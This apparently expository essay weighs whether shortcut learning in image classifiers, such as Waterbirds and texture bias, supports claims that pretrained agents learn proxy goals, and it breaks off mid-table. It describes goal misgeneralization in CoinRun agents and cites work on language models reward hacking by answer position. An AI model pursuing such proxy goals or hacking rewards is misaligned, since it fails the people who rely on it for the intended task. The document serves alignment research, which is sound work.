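# Whether shortcut learning in image classifiers is evidence about the goals of large pretrained agents

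## The argument from image classifiers to agents

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning system follows a rule that works on data like its training data but fails elsewhere. Many of the best-known cases come from image classifiers, programs that assign a category such as "cow" or "pneumonia" to a picture. These cases interest researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies whether AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. The researchers worry that a capable AI agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps, could learn a goal that matches the intended one on the training tasks but departs from it later. Some of them treat the classifier cases as early evidence that this will happen.

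An image classifier gives one answer to one picture, while an agent may search the web, run code and revise its plan several times before it finishes. Inferring something about an agent's goals from shortcut learning in classifiers depends on several separate claims, and a reader can accept some of them without accepting the rest.

### Shortcuts in a classifier

Engineers train an image classifier on a large collection of pictures that people have labelled. The classifier is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. The network outputs a label for a picture, a formula scores the output, and a procedure called stochastic gradient descent changes each number slightly in the direction that would have improved the score. After millions of rounds, the network labels similar pictures correctly. The engineers never specify how to recognize a cow, for example, and they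 usually know little about the rule the network uses.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which later alignment papers cite on the subject, describes a classifier that recognises cows in ordinary photographs but fails when the cow is not on grass. Most cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass predicted the label, and the network used it. This is a *shortcut*, a decision rule that works on the training distribution (the range of cases from which the training data come) but fails where the intended rule would still work. The animal itself is the *intended feature*, the property the designers want the system to respond to.

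A toy experiment in the same article shows how little the training data may determine which rule a network learns. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with this layout, but fell to random guessing when location no longer matched shape. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. People use shape, but nothing in the training images favoured that rule over the others, and the network used location.

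*Underspecification* means that several different rules or goals fit the training signal equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes it in terms of a network's parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Two settings of the parameters can both score well on the training data but give different outputs on the test data, so the training score doesn't determine which one the network learns. That depends on chance, such as the random numbers the network starts from, and on *inductive bias*, the assumptions built into the learner. Geirhos and colleagues trace inductive bias to four components: the network's architecture, the training data, the scoring formula and the optimisation procedure. They note that the most common scoring formula for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

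*Availability* is how easily a network can extract a feature from its input; papers on language models call it extractability. A network can ignore a feature that predicts the label perfectly and rely on a more available one. Availability depends on the learner as well as on the feature. The network in the star-and-moon experiment was fully connected, a design that makes position easy to pick up. Geirhos and colleagues remark that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have taken the location shortcut. They compare this to the way speakers drift towards whatever takes the least effort, which depends on the anatomy of their speech organs and on the language they already have. The effect of the language a speaker already has is the relevant part for language models, because quite different features may be easy to extract for a model that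 has already trained on a vast body of text.

Ordinary testing does not expose a shortcut, because test pictures from the same source also show cows on grass. Researchers instead use a *conflict test*, which consists of cases, such as a cow on a beach, where the intended feature and the shortcut imply different answers even though they agreed in training. A related measure is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature where the system does worst. Suppose 950 of 1,000 test photographs show cows on grass or camels on sand, and 50 show the reverse. A classifier that relies entirely on background scores 95 per cent overall but gets every cow on sand wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero.

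### Pretrained agents and their goals

A *pretrained agent* is a language model that developers train in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict how each passage continues. Researchers call this self-supervised learning because the text already contains the right answers, so no one has to label it. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to act over many steps with tools. It tries out actions, a reward function scores the results, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses this sequence as its working model of how developers might build AI at or above human level. In that working model, a network learns the reward function from human feedback, and developers may also add other reward signals and access to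 tools.

A *goal* here is an outcome that a system, judging by its behaviour, brings about by varied means and despite obstacles. Shah and colleagues also define goals by behaviour, and they state that their definition requires neither an internal representation of the goal nor a "desire" to pursue it. Ngo and colleagues use a stricter notion, the internally represented goal, which they ascribe to systems that consistently select behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

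A *proxy goal* differs from the intended goal but coincided with it in training. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent trained with a correct reward competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. The usual example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021). They trained a small network to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The reward was correct because the agent received it only for reaching the coin. This distinguishes the case from one with a *flawed reward*, which reinforces behaviour the designers did not want even during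 training.

If the CoinRun agent had bumped into walls or stood still, its failure would have been one of capability rather than of goals. Langosco and colleagues admit that this distinction is hard to draw for classifiers and other systems that learn from labelled examples. When a classifier calls a cow on a beach a camel, there is no further behaviour to show whether it was competently pursuing the wrong goal.

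### Four premises

The texts that connect classifiers with agents tend to run several steps together. Taken apart, the argument has four premises:

1. Image classifiers often rely on an available feature over the intended one.
2. The cause is general to networks that learn by gradient descent, and does not lie in anything peculiar to pictures or labels.
3. Agent training is underspecified in the same way, and proxies are more available than intended goals.
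4. What an agent learns under these conditions is a goal.

If all four hold, agents that developers train by present methods will tend to acquire proxy goals.

Ajeya Cotra draws the link most plainly, in a 2021 guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog *Cold Takes*. She asks the reader to imagine learning the made-up word "thneeb" from a set of red objects that share a shape, and then choosing between an object with the right shape and one with the right colour. People go by shape. She writes that a neural network would likely go by colour, because it is "easier" for gradient descent to find a model that recognises colour, for reasons researchers do not really understand. That model already has perfect accuracy, so there is little pressure to find a different one. She then imagines a model trained to design drugs. Early in training, a better grasp of chemistry and physics nearly always leads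 to better drugs and so to more human approval. Suppose a motivation to understand chemistry and physics is easier for training to find than a motivation to win approval, "just as" a model that goes by colour is easier to find than one that goes by shape. The model then ends up with scientific curiosity as its goal and treats useful drugs as a by-product.

That passage relies on all four premises, and the words "just as" express premises 2 and 3. Cotra presents the drug model as a hypothetical and gives no independent reason why training should find curiosity more easily. She later reports that optimists about alignment use the same comparison to argue the opposite. They expect training to find "the model that just answers all questions honestly" easily, like the model that recognises red, while pessimists compare honest and helpful models to the shape-recogniser. Both camps can therefore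 accept all the classifier findings. They disagree about which goal training an agent would more easily produce, and classifiers' preference for colour over shape has no bearing on that.

Langosco and colleagues make the comparison more cautiously. They write that goal misgeneralization can resemble what happens when models trained on labels use unreliable features, and they call both "a form of competent misgeneralization". They say goal misgeneralization requires a training environment diverse enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the intended objective in training but not afterwards. They think almost every realistic task meets both conditions, but they call the conditions "by no means sufficient" and say the outcome depends mostly on whether inductive bias favours the proxy. They expect proxies to be easier to learn for two reasons. A proxy may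 rest on simpler features, for which they cite Geirhos and colleagues, and, independently of anything found in image classifiers, it may yield reward more often during training than the intended objective does.

One of their experiments comes close to Cotra's thneebs. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line at random positions in a maze, then placed it in mazes that held a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem, the agent headed for the gem 89 per cent of the time (102 runs). It therefore favoured colour over shape, a preference already familiar from classifiers. This gives only modest support for extending the argument to agents, because the agent was a small network that worked from pixels. The feature it preferred was still visual, and the classifier results would lead one to expect preferences among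 visual features in any system that processes images.

Shah and colleagues' framework covers both classifiers and agents, so their argument doesn't depend on an analogy between the two. They describe learning as the search for a function from inputs to outputs. A classifier maps pictures to labels, and an agent maps situations, or histories of observations, to actions. Either can have two parameter settings that agree in training and differ at test. This supports the part of premise 3 about underspecification. Inductive bias and chance determine which setting training will favour in an agent, as they do in a classifier.

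*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) describes goal misgeneralization as similar to shortcut learning, but with an emphasis on shortcut reward functions "rather than shortcut policies". A policy is a rule for choosing actions, so a shortcut policy might be "press right". A shortcut reward function could be "being at the right-hand end is good", which an agent can pursue in many ways, including ways that no training level required. Premise 4 is the step from shortcut policies to shortcut reward functions. Image classifiers cannot support this step, because a classifier does nothing over time that would distinguish the two. Cotra notes that some optimists doubt this step and expect advanced models to act like tools, or largely out of habit, and to have no long-term goals at all.

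Work from 2026 applies the vocabulary of shortcut learning to language models. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term "shortcut" for cases where an agent calls a tool because of superficial cues in the prompt and not because the task requires it. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models that learn to pick an answer by its position in a multiple-choice list, and presents them as a language-model instance of the CoinRun failure. In both cases, researchers looked for the pattern directly in language models instead of inferring it from image classifiers.

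### How much of premise 3 has a proof

Underspecification in agent training is the best-supported part of the argument, and two papers formalize it mathematically. One of them, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), defines "goal-environment ambiguity" as a situation in which a training environment does not distinguish the training objective from some substantially different one. A lemma shows only that training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the different objective once conditions change.

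Abdel Sadek and colleagues quantify the same idea. They imagine a mouse searching mazes for cheese that is usually in one corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the corner. Most mazes do not distinguish the two goals, because going to the corner is also the best way to get the cheese. The share of training mazes that do distinguish them is α, and ε is how far a policy's average training score, on a scale from 0 to 1, can fall below the best possible and still count as good enough. Their first theorem is that whenever α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough in training yet pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment. If a share β of deployment mazes distinguish the goals, and pursuing the proxy lowers the score by at least C in each of them, this policy falls short of the best achievable score by more than β times C.

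The theorem's reasoning can be illustrated with a mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze. If the cheese is elsewhere in only one training maze in a thousand, the mouse loses at most a thousandth of the attainable score. Training that stops within a thousandth of the maximum score could therefore still produce this mouse. If the cheese is away from the corner in nearly every maze after deployment, the mouse will fail in nearly all of them.

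The theorem establishes that such a policy exists among the acceptable ones, but a policy that sends the mouse to the cheese is acceptable too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that they characterise the possibility of goal misgeneralization and do not model inductive bias, so the theorem does not show which policy training would produce. Availability was supposed to answer that question, but neither paper contains a comparable proof for agents, so the second half of premise 3 has to rest on experiments.

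### When a result carries over

Other sciences have long had to decide when a finding from one setting holds in another. An experiment has *external validity* to the extent that its result generalises to other populations, settings, treatments and measurements. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, complain that the literature consists mostly of "threats", explanations of what might go wrong when someone transports a result, and seldom states the assumptions that would justify doing so. They suspect this is because citing threats looks prudent, while stating an assumption invites attack. Disputes over classifiers and agents could easily go the same way, with one side listing differences and the other listing resemblances. The four premises are an attempt to state the assumptions that would justify applying findings about classifiers to agents.

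Pearl and Bareinboim call their own version of the problem *transportability*: the licence to transfer a causal effect, learned from experiments in one population, to another population in which only observation is possible. Their running example is a randomised trial in Los Angeles whose result someone wants to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the effect in New York follows from the formula

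P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

Here do(x) means that experimenters set the treatment to x, y is the outcome, z is age, and the asterisk marks New York. The formula takes the effect at each age in Los Angeles and weights it by how common that age is in New York. If, to use invented figures, a treatment helps 10 per cent of younger patients and 30 per cent of older ones, it will help 20 per cent of patients in a city with equal numbers of each, and 25 per cent in a city where three quarters of patients are older.

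Now let z stand for language proficiency, which is correlated with age but does not affect the outcome, and suppose that no one has recorded age. The cities differ in proficiency. The Los Angeles result applies unchanged to New York if New Yorkers simply learn the language younger and the two populations are equally old, but not if the difference in proficiency reflects a difference in age. The recorded data can be identical in both cases. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that transportability is a causal notion, not a statistical one, because knowing whether a result carries over requires knowing which process makes the populations differ.

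A *selection diagram* shows causes and effects, with an extra marker wherever two populations might differ. Where there is no marker, the populations are assumed to be the same. If every variable has a marker, nothing learned in one population applies to the other. *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim, 2013) describes the task as deciding whether the populations' commonalities override their differences.

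Nobody has a causal diagram of neural-network training detailed enough for these formulas, so they can help organise the argument here but can't be used to calculate an answer. A diagram for classifiers and pretrained agents would need markers at the data, the training signal (a reward for a course of action instead of a correct label) and whatever the network has learned beforehand. Premise 2 is that no marker is needed at the step where several rules fit and training settles on the most available one. Geirhos and colleagues give some support for this by finding similar behaviour well outside computer vision. A language model did better than chance at judging arguments by detecting the word "not", and rats that seemed to discriminate colours in a maze were smelling the paint. Because rats are very different learners from artificial networks, their example makes the pattern look general,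 but it also suggests that gradient descent may not be what produces it.

### The extrapolator's circle

The philosopher Daniel Steel treats the same problem in his book *Across the Boundaries*, with animal experiments as the leading case. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews the book and connects its theme to research on language models. The default approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, perversely, this makes an extrapolation seem better justified the less anyone knows about the two systems, because they will have fewer reasons to doubt it.

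One way to support the extrapolation is to check first that the relevant causes are the same in both systems, but a researcher who knew the target's causes well enough to check would already have the answer and would not need the model. Steel calls this the *extrapolator's circle*. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) gives a simple version. Suppose X causes Y in population A by way of Z. To find out whether the same chain operates in population B, a researcher would have to learn that X causes Z and Z causes Y there. These two facts would already show that X causes Y in B, without any evidence from A.

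Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, in which a researcher compares the two systems only at stages where they are likely to differ in important ways, preferably late stages through which the whole effect must pass. His example is aflatoxin, a group of mould toxins that cause liver cancer in rats but were not found to do so in mice. Researchers could not deliberately expose people to the toxin. All three species metabolized it similarly at first, but at the next stage only mice detoxified it very effectively. Rats were therefore the better model for humans, and researchers could conclude this without tracing the entire process in humans.

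The comparison between mice and rats is a reason for caution about the argument from classifiers to agents. Mice and rats shared the first stage, and the difference that mattered came after it. Similarly, classifiers and pretrained agents are both trained by gradient descent, but the agents also go through a long stage of text prediction. The classifier experiments can't establish whether that stage neutralises the tendency to learn shortcuts or leaves it untouched.

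Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method, comparative process tracing, goes far enough in policy research. He distinguishes attributive extrapolation, which asks whether a known cause produced an effect already observed in the target, from predictive extrapolation, which forecasts an effect not yet observed. The method suits attribution, but he argues that it offers little help with prediction when the only evidence from the target is quantitative and observational. Researchers face an attributive question when they ask whether an existing agent follows a spurious cue for the same reason a classifier does. They can investigate it by experimenting on the agent, which toxicologists could not do with people. Forecasts about more capable agents, or about situations that no one can safely stage, are predictive. Evidence from simpler systems would be most valuable for these forecasts, but the circle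 is also hardest to escape there.

### Three strengths of transfer

"Evidence about the goals of agents" can mean evidence for any of three claims, which vary widely in strength. *Existence transfer* is the claim that shortcut learning can occur in agents. *Mechanism transfer* is the claim that it has the same cause in agents as in classifiers. *Rate transfer* is the claim that it occurs about as often in both.

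Existence transfer needs the underspecification half of premise 3, so that a wrong rule can survive training. It also needs premise 4 if the failure in question is a proxy goal and not just a bad habit. Premise 1 contributes an example of the pattern, but the word "often" in it is unnecessary. Premise 2 is not needed, because a failure can occur in two kinds of system for unrelated reasons. Direct demonstrations in agents are better evidence than any inference from image classifiers. For small game-playing agents, CoinRun establishes that the failure occurs, provided that running to the end of the level counts as a goal.

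Mechanism transfer requires premises 1 and 2 and the availability half of premise 3. It also requires premise 4 if the claim is that the same cause produces proxy goals, but not if the claim concerns only shortcuts, because a language model could pick answers by position for the same reason that a classifier relies on grass, without having any goal. Experiments could also show that mechanism transfer is wrong. If availability is the common cause, then making a shortcut harder to extract should reduce reliance on it in agents, as it should in classifiers, even when the shortcut predicts reward as well as before.

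Rate transfer needs every premise and more. Khosrowi distinguishes three levels at which populations can differ: how the relevant variables are distributed, how strongly each of them acts, and whether the causal structure is the same. Mechanism transfer requires the same causal structure. Rate transfer also requires the same strengths and distributions, unless someone knows the differences and can correct for them. In agent training this would mean knowing how closely proxies follow the intended goal, how much more available they are, and how many training tasks tell them apart. Small changes in such quantities can have large effects. Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent went after the coin far more reliably when just 2 per cent of training levels had the coin in a random place. Yang and colleagues report that shortcut formation in their tool-using agents was "not universal".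 Even the rat evidence didn't establish a rate for humans. Rats carried less of the DNA damage that aflatoxin causes than humans did, so the effect in rats could count at best as a lower bound.

### An invented calculation

A calculation with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows roughly how much the classifier results could support a conclusion about agents. All the figures are invented.

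Take the hypothesis that shortcut learning has a general cause, as premise 2 asserts, and give it a prior probability of 0.5. Suppose that the classifier results had a probability of 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.3 if it is false. The revised probability is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75

Raising the probability of the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75 is a substantial change, but it can have a much smaller effect on the probability that agents acquire proxy goals. Suppose that agents acquire proxy goals with probability 0.4 if the hypothesis is true and 0.2 if it is false, and that the classifier results bear on agents only through the hypothesis. The probability of proxy goals is then 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.30 before the results and 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.35 after them, an increase of 5 percentage points, compared with 25 for the hypothesis.

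The change in the conclusion's probability equals the change in the hypothesis's probability (0.25) multiplied by the difference between the two conditional probabilities (0.4 minus 0.2). Changing one input at a time shows which inputs matter.

| Input altered | General cause, before and after | Proxy goals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.35 |
| Classifier results far less likely if the hypothesis is false (0.03 in place of 0.3) | 0.50 → 0.97 | 0.30 → 0.39 |
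| Hypothesis nearly accepted beforehand (prior of 0.9) | 0.90 → 0.96 | 0.38 → 0.39 |
| Proxy goals much more likely under the hypothesis (0.8 in place of 0.4) | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.65 |
| Proxy goals equally likely either way (0.3 and 0.3) | 0.50 → 0.75 | 0.30 → 0.30 |

Even if better classifier experiments made us certain of the general cause, the probability of proxy goals would rise only to 0.40, the figure assumed for a world in which that hypothesis is true. Someone who already believed in the general cause would learn almost nothing from more of these experiments. The result depends mostly on the gap between 0.4 and 0.2, which represents how much a general tendency towards available features would affect what an agent comes to pursue (premises 3 and 4). Experiments on classifiers cannot determine the size of that gap.

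The classifier results also cannot establish whether they should raise or lower our credence that agents learn proxy goals. Suppose that Cotra's optimists are right and the intended goal is the most available one for a model that has already learned from human text. A general tendency to learn whatever is most available would then make proxy goals less likely. If the probability of proxy goals is 0.1 with this tendency and 0.2 without it, classifier results that raise our credence in the tendency from 0.5 to 0.75 lower our credence in proxy goals from 0.15 to 0.125.

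## What image classifiers rely on, and why

The cow on the beach example cannot show how strong the tendency in premise 1 is, or whether its cause is as general as premise 2 requires. To find out, researchers build image datasets in which they can vary how often the shortcut and the intended feature agree, or how hard the shortcut is to extract. They then measure how the network's answers change.

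### Birds on the wrong background

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, now a standard test for shortcut learning. Each image shows a bird cut out of one photograph and pasted onto a new background of either water (ocean or lake) or land (forest). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The network has to classify the bird as a waterbird or a landbird, so the bird is the intended feature and the background is the spurious one.

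In the training set, 95 per cent of each type of bird appears on the matching background. The 4,795 training images include 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. In the test set, half of each type appears on each background, which provides enough images of the rare combinations to measure accuracy on them reliably. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's accuracy by its share of the training set when they calculate the average.

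They took a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further. Its average accuracy on the test images was 97.3 per cent, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing between two answers.

The same network had labelled every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the background would have got 240 training images wrong, so the training signal did slightly favour the bird over the background. The network plausibly used the background for most images and memorised many of the exceptions. Two further runs fit this explanation. In one, after a single pass through the training data, test accuracy was 93.8 per cent on average and 6.7 per cent in the worst group, close to the 95 per cent and zero that the background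 rule would give. In the other, Sagawa and colleagues strongly penalised large parameters, which makes memorising harder, and the network got 95.7 per cent on average and 21.3 per cent in its worst group.

The gap also appears outside bird pictures. In a data set of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men. A classifier trained on it to tell blond from dark hair had an accuracy of 94.8 per cent on average and 41.1 per cent in its worst group. BERT, a language model, was trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions. It scored 82.5 per cent on average and 65.7 per cent in its worst group.

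Sagawa and colleagues closed much of the gap by training the network to do well on whichever group it handled worst. Combined with the strong penalty, this raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 21.3 to 84.6 per cent. But the method needs a background label for every training image, so someone must already know what the shortcut is.

Sagawa and colleagues chose all three data sets because each has a known spurious feature. The data sets are good evidence of what networks do when such a feature is present, but they cannot show how often ordinary data contains one, and premise 1 also depends on that frequency.

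### Simple features first

One proposed cause is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of gradient descent to find simple rules before complicated ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly et al., 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as that feature allows. (This is not the Shah who worked on goal misgeneralization.) If all the positive examples lie on one side of a point and all the negative ones on the other, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four pieces.

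Shuffling the values of one feature across the test examples, while leaving everything else alone, shows whether a trained network uses that feature. A drop in accuracy to 50 per cent means the network depended on the feature, and no change means the network didn't use it.

They then trained networks on artificial data with one single-cut feature and many banded features, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The networks relied entirely on the single-cut feature, even when there were 249 banded ones. Networks could learn the banded features too, since they reached 100 per cent accuracy with them once the single-cut feature had been removed.

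A version with pictures gave the same result. Each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard architectures classified these images by the digit, and shuffling the vehicles had no effect. GoogLeNet, one of the four, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when classifying the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95 per cent of the time, while every complex feature predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple feature, and their test accuracy stopped at about 95 per cent. Underspecification does not fully explain this, because a strictly better rule was available and the networks did not learn it. They had fitted 98 per cent or more of the training examples, so, as with Waterbirds, there was little training error left to move them towards the better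 rule.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. The proof uses data with a single-cut feature, a three-band feature and many inputs of pure noise. Under their assumptions about starting values and step size, training puts a large weight on the single-cut feature and hardly changes the weight on the three-band feature. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023), Morwani, Batra and colleagues object that such demonstrations use semi-synthetic data because the field lacks a general definition of a feature. They offer a rigorous definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer.

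It is less certain that these findings hold for ordinary photographs. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues only conjecture that they apply more widely, and they assume, without testing it, that spurious features in real data are usually the simple ones. For example, nobody has counted how many straight cuts are needed to distinguish a forest from a lake in photographs.

### Predictive features and available ones

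Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, treat simplicity as one of several things that can make a feature available. They vary availability independently of *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label.

Hermann and colleagues generate each artificial input from two numbers, one for the intended feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of each number matches the label with a chosen probability, called the feature's predictivity. They then spread each number across the input's 100 values and multiply it by an amplification factor. A large factor represents a feature that recurs in many parts of the input or varies over a wide range. They can also pass a feature through layers of a random network, so that the learner has to undo the scrambling before using the feature.

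Some use of a shortcut is reasonable when both features carry information about the label. The *shortcut bias* is therefore the trained network's reliance on the shortcut minus the calculated reliance of the statistically best classifier.

When both features predicted the label 90 per cent of the time, networks relied more on the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the other feature. This bias towards the amplified feature was larger in deeper networks. It was much smaller in linear networks, whose units only add and scale their inputs, than in networks with nonlinear units.

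A mathematical analysis points the same way. It concerns a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. Let a be a feature's amplification, and let μ be the distance of its class average from zero, in standard deviations. A larger μ means a more predictive feature. Let ζ be the network's sensitivity to a feature, measured by how the learned function responds when someone rescales that feature. With s for the shortcut and c for the intended ("core") feature, the result is

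|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| has the same sign as (a_s μ_s)² − (a_c μ_c)²

The network is thus more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. For example, using figures that are not from the paper, an intended feature that is right 90 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.28, and a shortcut that is right 85 per cent of the time has a μ of about 1.04. The network is then more sensitive to the shortcut if the shortcut's amplification is more than about 1.24 times that of the intended feature. If the shortcut is right only 60 per cent of the time, its μ is about 0.25, and its amplification must be more than about five times that of the intended feature.

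In a linear network, by contrast, the two sensitivities are equal regardless of the amplification. Gradient descent trains both kinds of network, so in this account gradient descent alone cannot produce the bias. Premise 2 should therefore refer to nonlinear networks trained by gradient descent. This narrows the premise only slightly, because modern classifiers and language models are all nonlinear.

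Hermann and colleagues' theorem is too narrow to show that the bias is, as they call it, an "inevitable consequence" of nonlinear architectures. The proof covers only networks with one hidden layer, assumes tightly clustered data and replaces the exact description of the ReLU network with a quadratic approximation. The first eight derivatives are also equal, so the difference between the two sensitivities appears only in the ninth. The theorem therefore gives the direction of the bias, but its size has to be measured in experiments.

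In some of those experiments, Hermann and colleagues used images of a circle and a square whose colours each carried information about the label, and varied the sizes of the shapes. A ResNet-18, a smaller version of the ResNet-50, relied more on the larger shape even when its colour was less predictive. This may explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

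They tested the explanation on Waterbirds. They held the bird's predictivity at 99 per cent and made the background steadily more predictive. Accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much faster than it would for the best possible classifier. They then made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing the background's colour. Each change improved accuracy on the conflicting images, and the effect also occurred in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

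Enlarging the bird is an ambiguous test because it also makes the intended feature more available. Removing the background's colour is a cleaner test because it makes the background harder to extract without changing how often it occurs with the same label. Testing whether the mechanism transfers to agents would require the same kind of experiment on them.

### Features that networks learn but underuse

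A network that classifies birds by their background may still have learned to recognise the birds themselves. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, examined this by dividing a network into two parts. The earlier layers turn the picture into a list of features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of these features for each label. If the network fails on images where the bird and background conflict, the earlier layers may lack the intended feature, or the last layer may give it too little weight.

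Researchers trained networks on versions of Waterbirds with different proportions of matching backgrounds, then tested them on ordinary test images and on images of birds against plain grey.

| Training birds on the matching background | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary test images | Worst-group accuracy, birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

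The network in the bottom row was never trained on images of waterbirds in forests or landbirds over water, and its worst-group accuracy in the conflict test was below chance. But it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data, so it could use the bird itself to classify an image when the background was uninformative.

Kirichenko and colleagues then replaced only the last layer of a network trained in the usual way, fitting the new layer on a small set of images in which background and bird type were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, slightly above the 91.4 per cent of the best rival method in their comparison, which used background labels throughout training. Average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, as one would expect, since the background helps on most of the images in the average. On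 the celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent.

These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their features for recognising birds may have come from there and not from Waterbirds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images with a digit above a second picture, including the digit-and-vehicle images that Shah, Tamuly and colleagues had used. When the digit matched the label in 95 or 99 per cent of training images, a simple classifier fitted to the network's internal features could recover the second picture's class with nearly the best possible accuracy. When the digit matched every time, this still worked well if the second picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but much less well if it was a vehicle, which is far harder to classify than a digit. A network can therefore fail to learn the intended feature properly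 if the shortcut is perfectly predictive in training and much simpler than that feature.

Both teams' results can be correct, because shuffling the vehicles tests what the network's answers depend on, while Kirichenko and colleagues measured what information its internal features contain. A more careful version of premise 1 is therefore that classifiers often *use* an available feature over the intended one, but in many cases have learned both.

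For the argument about agents, it is encouraging that a small correction can bring out an intended feature the network already has. But the correction requires examples on which the shortcut fails, so the designer must know or suspect what the shortcut is. Finding an intended concept inside a network is also not evidence that the network's behaviour depends on it.

Two groups trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds by standard methods. Sagawa and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 60.0 per cent, and Kirichenko and colleagues got 74.9 per cent. If details of the training recipe can change worst-group accuracy by 15 points for the same architecture and task, there is little reason to expect the rate of shortcut reliance in classifiers to predict the rate in agents.

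### Texture and its revision

Image classifiers use texture as a shortcut, as well as backgrounds. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and several co-authors showed this in the cue-conflict experiment. They used neural style transfer to combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as the shape of a boat with the texture of a chair. People usually identified the images by shape, but convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually classified them by texture. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a standard ResNet-50 went by shape only 21.4 per cent of the time on this test.

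The finding became a leading example of how networks differ from people. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that faults in the method account for much of it, and they identify three:

- The "texture" taken from an object also carried its colour and pieces of its outline, so a network that named the texture class may have been responding to those.
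- The texture covered the whole image, background included, while the shape occupied only part of it. A network that pools evidence from all over the picture received more of the texture signal.
- The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes of the categories, which may have nudged them towards shape.

They also object to the forced choice itself. It shows which of two cues a network follows when they conflict, but the network may also depend heavily on the other cue. So they removed one kind of information at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

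The photographs came from 16 everyday categories, with 50 images in each. Burgert and colleagues removed texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps edges. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffling the patches. A six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape, meaning the contours of an object's parts. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people viewed the images, each shown for a fifth of a second. The table gives each viewer's accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of its accuracy on the originals.

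| | Without texture | Without overall shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
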